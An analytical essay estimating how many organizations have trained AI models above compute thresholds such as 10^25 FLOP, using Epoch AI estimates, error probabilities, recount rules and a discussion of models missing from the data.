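A count of organizations above a compute threshold can be wrong because a model's compute estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold or because a developer's large model is missing from the data. At 10^25 FLOP, the usual errors in the estimates imply that about 10 of the 12 organizations on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list belong there. Organizations that passed the threshold but were left off, because their estimates were slightly too low or they had no compute figure, probably offset most of these errors, so the true number at that date was probably between 9 and 14. At 10^23 FLOP, missing models are the bigger source of error, and the count is almost certainly too low.

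### The chance that one model is above the line

Compute estimates tend to be wrong by a multiple, such as twice too high or three times too low. A reasonable way to describe the error is therefore a bell curve (a normal distribution) on a logarithmic scale. The confidence labels that Epoch AI uses give its width, since each label is a 90% interval that extends by the same factor f above and below the estimate E. In a normal distribution 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation in orders of magnitude is

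σ = log10(f) / 1.645

and the chance that the true training compute exceeds a threshold T is

P = Φ(log10(E / T) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Claude 3 Opus has an estimated training compute of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is good to within 10x, σ is 0.61. The base-10 logarithm of 1.6 is 0.20, about a third of σ, so the model has a 63% chance of being above 10^25. For estimates good to within 3x, the chance is about 56% for Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10^25, and about 98% for Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25.

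Only the ratio of the estimate to the threshold matters, so the same figures apply at 10^23 or 10^26.

| Estimate divided by threshold | Good to within 3x | Good to within 10x | Good to within 31x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| 2 | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 87% | 78% |
| 10 | above 99% | 95% | 86% |

Likewise, a model whose training compute is estimated at half the threshold has a 15% chance of actually being above the threshold if the estimate is accurate to within 3x, and a 31% chance if it is accurate to within 10x.

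These results depend heavily on the label, and the labels are coarse. GPT-4's training compute, estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, has a 70% chance of being above 10^25 if the estimate is accurate to within 10x, and a 64% chance if Epoch AI's Speculative label applies. The chance is about 90% using GPT-4's own interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, which is based on the reported chips and training time. This figure is more believable because it uses what is known about this particular run.

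For well-documented models the labels are too wide. Even the narrowest label would give Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, at 7.9 × 10^24, a 36% chance of being above 10^25. Alibaba disclosed both the parameters and the training tokens, so the real chance is close to zero. (Benchmark imputation, when Epoch AI tested it on this model, did put it above the line.)

### Adding up the chances

The expected number of organizations above a threshold is the sum of their individual chances of being above it. The mid-2025 list grades its estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative but doesn't give intervals for these grades. The table below assumes intervals of 3x, 10x and 31x, respectively. For each organization, it uses the finished model with the best chance of being above 10^25 FLOP. The last column gives the chance that at least one of the organization's listed models is above that threshold,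 assuming that the errors for different models are unrelated.

| Organization | Best-supported model | Estimate (FLOP) | Assumed error | Chance, that model alone | Chance, any listed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3x | above 99% | above 99% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3x | 98% | 98% |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3x | 91% | 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 10x | 91% | above 99% |
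| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 31x | 90% | above 99% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 10x | 87% | 95% |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10x | 82% | 93% |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3x | 81% | 81% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10x | 70% | 86% |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3x | 56% | 56% |
| Saudi Aramco | Metabrain | 1.05 × 10^25 | 10x | 51% | 51% |
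| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3x | 50% | 75% |
| Expected count | | | | 9.5 | 10.3 |

Even with the more generous figures, the chance that all twelve organizations belong on the list is only about 12%.

The last column is too high in places because many of the errors are related. Epoch AI used its Inflection-2 figure for Inflection-2.5, so the second model adds no evidence about whether Inflection crossed 10^25. The estimate for Mistral Large 2 is partly based on the one for Mistral Large, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ByteDance's 91% is also doubtful, because *Compute-intensive models* labels the same Doubao-pro estimate Speculative, which would reduce ByteDance's chance to 67%.

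The percentages in the column for a single model are too low for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three have almost certainly passed 10^25, given their chips, their spending and their later models without compute figures. Setting them to 100% raises the first sum from 9.5 to 9.8.

Estimates for different organizations can also share the same error. This doesn't change the expected count, because the chances add up the same way, but it makes the actual count much harder to predict. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the count would usually be within two of the sum of the chances. If every estimate were double the true figure, only 8 organizations would be above 10^25. If every estimate were half the true figure, the count would be about 16, because Reka, Alibaba, China Telecom and Amazon would also be above the threshold.

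An error that uniform is unlikely, because the estimates come from different methods and a few developers stated their totals. The most plausible shared error is in the imputation curves, which contribute to the best-supported figure for five of the twelve organizations (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Zhipu and Mistral). The organization count is not very sensitive to this error. If every imputed figure were 2.2 times too high, the average error in Epoch AI's test, all five would still have a model above 10^25. If the figures were five times too high, Google would be right at 10^25, but other evidence would still put a model from each of the other four above it: GPT-4's reported hardware, the training costs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large, and the token count that Zhipu disclosed for GLM-4.

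The sum should also include models estimated to be just below the line. With an error of 3x, Reka Core has a 40% chance of being above 10^25, Qwen2.5-72B 36%, China Telecom's TeleChat2-115B 29% and Amazon's Nova Pro about 22%. Together they add 1.3 expected organizations, which brings the total to about 11.6. That is close to the published 12, but partly by luck, since the Qwen figure at least is much too high.

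The calculation is also biased in the other direction, because it treats an estimate as equally likely to be too high or too low even though smaller models are more common than larger ones. At the end of 2024, about 22 organizations had their largest known model between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and 11 had one above 10^25. When a very rough estimate is slightly above the line, the true figure is therefore more likely to be below it than the formula implies. The chances for Aramco and Mistral Large are probably somewhat lower than the table gives, though it is hard to say by how much.

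At 10^26 FLOP, a single choice of evidence can matter more than all of this. On the mid-2025 list, Grok-3 has a 99% chance of being above the threshold and Claude Opus 4 has a 58% chance. Three models with listed figures below the threshold could also be above it: GPT-4.5 (37%), Gemini 1.0 Ultra (31%) and the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth (16%). Together these chances give an expected count of 2.4 organizations, compared with a published count of two. But the hardware evidence for GPT-4.5 gives a range of 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. If that range is treated as a 90% interval, GPT-4.5 has a 93% chance of being above the threshold, and the expected count rises to 3.0.

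### Stricter and looser recounts

Changing the inclusion rule and recounting also shows how fragile the count of 12 is, and it doesn't require assuming a particular error distribution.

| Rule | Organizations above 10^25 | Which ones drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Every model on the mid-2025 list | 12 | |
| At least one estimate of 2 × 10^25 or more | 8 | Nvidia, Huawei, Inflection AI, Aramco |
| At least one high-precision estimate | 7 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral, Aramco |
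| A high-precision estimate of 2 × 10^25 or more | 3 | All but xAI, Meta and ByteDance |
| Whole 90% interval above 10^25 | 2 | All but xAI and Meta |

The high-precision rule is the worst of these as a guide to who can train large models. It excludes the three most prominent developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but keeps Inflection AI, because precision depends on what a developer disclosed, not on the size of its models.

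The 2 × 10^25 rule is more sensible because it allows for a twofold overestimate, but it treats all estimates as equally uncertain. It excludes Nvidia, at 1.8 × 10^25, even though Nvidia published the parameter count, token count and utilization for Nemotron-4. Nvidia's position above 10^25 is therefore safer than Mistral's, which the rule keeps. Aramco is the only organization that fails both rules. Excluding only Aramco gives 11, which is probably the best count for anyone who wants to be a little stricter without losing developers that clearly belong.

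The counts could also be too low. Epoch AI identified 22 more models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out. For some, the estimate's uncertainty interval reaches the threshold. Others have too few details for an estimate, but their leaderboard rank and their developer's resources suggest that they might be above it.

Epoch AI names only two of the 22 in its discussion, the video generators Kling and Seedance. Kling would add Kuaishou to the count, but Seedance would add no one because ByteDance is already included. The other developers have to be inferred from the criteria. Alibaba, Reka, China Telecom, Amazon and the Chinese start-up 01.AI all have models close enough to the threshold for their intervals to reach it. Epoch AI describes 01.AI's model, Yi-Lightning, as just under 10^25. Moonshot could qualify under the criterion for models with too few details,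 because its models from before July 2025 had no compute figure.

Adding Kuaishou and the five developers near the threshold would raise the mid-2025 count from 12 to 18, or 19 with Moonshot. The 22 models could raise it to at most 33, if each one except Seedance came from a different new developer, but that is far-fetched because large developers release several models and some of the 22 must be theirs. Even 18 is unlikely, because Epoch AI thinks each of the 22 is more likely below the threshold than above it. Adding one or two developers seems about right.

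Alibaba and Moonshot have since moved into the probable count of 15 for late 2026, so the uncertain models from 2025 now matter mainly for Kuaishou, Reka, China Telecom, Amazon and 01.AI.

### Models missing from the list

The probabilities above apply only to models with a compute estimate, which make up 38% of the database. Most of the others are surely too small to affect the counts, but Epoch AI also flags 521 models that were, or may have been, trained with at least 10^23 FLOP.

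The growth of that group looks suspiciously slow after September 2025. Epoch AI counted at least 324 such models in May 2025 and 453 in September 2025, an increase of 129 in about four months. The 521 come from a copy of the documentation from the second half of 2026, so the count rose by only 68 over roughly the next year. The three figures may not use exactly the same definition. Still, developers are unlikely to have lost interest in a scale that costs about $140,000 to reach, so the slowdown probably reflects models that Epoch AI has not yet added or could not assess.

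A count based only on notable models would miss far more. Of the 324 models in May 2025, 156 were notable, and Epoch AI had a specific compute estimate for 84 of those, about a quarter of the 324. For 2023, Epoch AI knew of 70 notable base models but had compute values for 44.

The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thinks this mostly reflects incomplete coverage, though part of the decline may be real. A small model may need years to collect enough citations or users to qualify as notable, while a very large one qualifies immediately because of its training cost. Leading developers also publish less than they used to.

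Closed models are the most likely to lack a training compute estimate. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public data on 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had an estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. Costa argues that analysts can't treat these gaps as random, because whether an estimate exists depends on the developer's habits, the type of access and the date.

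The contrast between 35 of 35 and 8 of 27 is probably exaggerated. Costa chose systems partly because they had the data needed to compare compute and capability, and says the sample is not a census. Downloadable models can lack figures too. Epoch AI's table of model scores lists no training compute for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. But the general pattern matches the one at 10^26, where none of the leading American companies' 2026 models has a published total.

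A missing model changes the count of organizations only if it would have been its developer's first above the threshold. An undisclosed OpenAI model would not affect the count at 10^25, because OpenAI is already included. But the count would be too low if a little-known company's first large model went unnoticed, and several kinds of company are easy to miss.

The most recent year in any tally is the least complete, because less prominent releases can take months to appear in Epoch AI's database. A company that has just crossed 10^23 FLOP for the first time is the kind of developer that Epoch AI adds late. Epoch AI says that its coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and probably worse in specialized fields such as audio generation. A reader who counts points on Epoch AI's interactive graph will miss even more models, because the graph shows only those with an estimate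 for the quantity plotted.

**Developers that announce in other languages.** Rahman and colleagues searched in 15 languages, including widely spoken ones, such as Hindi and Arabic, and those of countries with an active technology industry, such as Korean and Hebrew. They took the top 100 results from 2020 or later for three to six AI keywords in each language, using Google Translate for the Chinese search terms. They then automated the process to cover five languages a month, so that each would be searched every three months.

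Epoch AI's search leaves out Italian, Polish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, among other languages. Bulgaria, Finland, Poland and Ukraine appear in Our World in Data's country list even though the search didn't cover their main languages, so Epoch AI also finds models by other routes, such as Hugging Face. Those routes work best for downloadable models. A closed model that a bank or telecom company announced only in Indonesian could easily be missed.

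**Business software.** Cybersecurity companies and firms that sell software to other businesses rarely publish technical details. Rahman and colleagues give the security suite Darktrace, the anti-malware company McAfee and the custom chatbot service Dante as typical examples. Some products of this kind, such as the chat service YouChat and the writing tool Rytr, contained no new model and relied on OpenAI's models through its paid interface. In 2024, outsiders couldn't tell whether Salesforce's EinsteinGPT used an OpenAI model or a custom one.

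Such companies could well add to the count at 10^23 FLOP, where the cost is small. They are less likely to add to it at 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $14 million to reach, though Aramco, a company outside the technology industry, has at least claimed that size for its Metabrain model.

**Unannounced models.** Rahman and colleagues wrote that laboratories may keep large models secret and that they didn't know how many they had missed. They thought it would be useful to identify the organizations capable of training one, but didn't try. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that the largest models of a given time are probably public, while smaller ones may not be. That seems right for companies that sell access to their models, because they need to announce them to make money. It is less likely to hold for a government laboratory, a trading firm or a large company that trains a model only for its own staff,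 and there is no good way to estimate how many such cases exist.

All of these gaps make the counts too low. The effect is largest at 10^23, where the tally of at least 46 organizations at the end of 2024 left out developers whose models were all in the lower part of the range. The count at 10^25 is less likely to be missing many organizations, because training a model of that size takes thousands of chips for months and its owner usually wants customers.

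### Independent lists

A separate list of models would help show how many organizations are missing. The best candidate is a Stanford database described in *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2024). It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, and records how models, datasets and applications depend on each other. It has 568 entries from 117 organizations: 359 models, 112 datasets and 97 applications. The 2024 AI Index and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority have both used it.

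The Stanford database isn't built around training compute, so it can't be used to reproduce the counts above each threshold. Its 117 organizations also can't be compared directly with the 46 above 10^23, because many of the 117 made only datasets, applications or small models. But the database does record which models and products are built on someone else's, which could help remove universities and companies that appear above a threshold only because they fine-tuned a Meta model.

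In principle, two lists can also be used to estimate how many models are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to count animals. If one list has 100 large models, the other has 60 and they share 50, then the second list includes half of the models on the first. If it also includes half of all large models, there are about 120 in total, 10 of which are on neither list. The method only works if the lists are independent. If one was partly copied from the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate of missing models is too small.

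Epoch AI drew models for its database from older collections such as the Akronomicon. Its *Acknowledgements* also list Stanford's ecosystem graph, Stella Biderman's directory of language models, Alan Thompson's models table and the OpenCompass leaderboard for Chinese models as sources. These are most of the lists a researcher would use to check the database. A model may appear in both the database and one of these lists because Epoch AI copied it from there, so a match is weak evidence that either is complete. A model that appears in one of the lists but not in the database would be more informative, and looking for such models seems to be the most useful way to use the lists.

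None of this would provide independent compute figures. A list that records parameters and training tokens allows a new calculation, but the result can be badly wrong if it counts total rather than active parameters. For example, multiplying Qwen3-Max's one trillion total parameters by its 36 trillion tokens and by six gives 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make Alibaba the first Chinese developer above 10^26. Using the share of active parameters typical for such models gives about a twentieth to a thirtieth of that.

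Costa found a similar dependence on one source in another part of the field, where 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results came from one program run by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Costa calculates that this is equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources, and notes that repeated results from the same program can share its errors. Counts by compute depend even more on one source, since Epoch AI supplies nearly every figure. Costa's compute data came from Epoch AI and Our World in Data, so the audit can't be used to check those counts.

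Records of who owns AI chips could provide a check that doesn't start from a list of models. They can suggest which companies have the means to cross a threshold, but can't show which have done so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But these companies rent much of it out, so the owner of a cluster is often not the developer that trains on it. A list of the five largest owners would omit OpenAI and Anthropic.

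Developers have the missing numbers. Rahman and colleagues noted in 2024 that the EU AI Act and a US executive order both set reporting requirements based on training compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU requirement, which applies at 10^25 FLOP, remains. A public list of the models reported under it would be the first real check on the count of 12, and probably the quickest way to settle whether DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot belong in that count.
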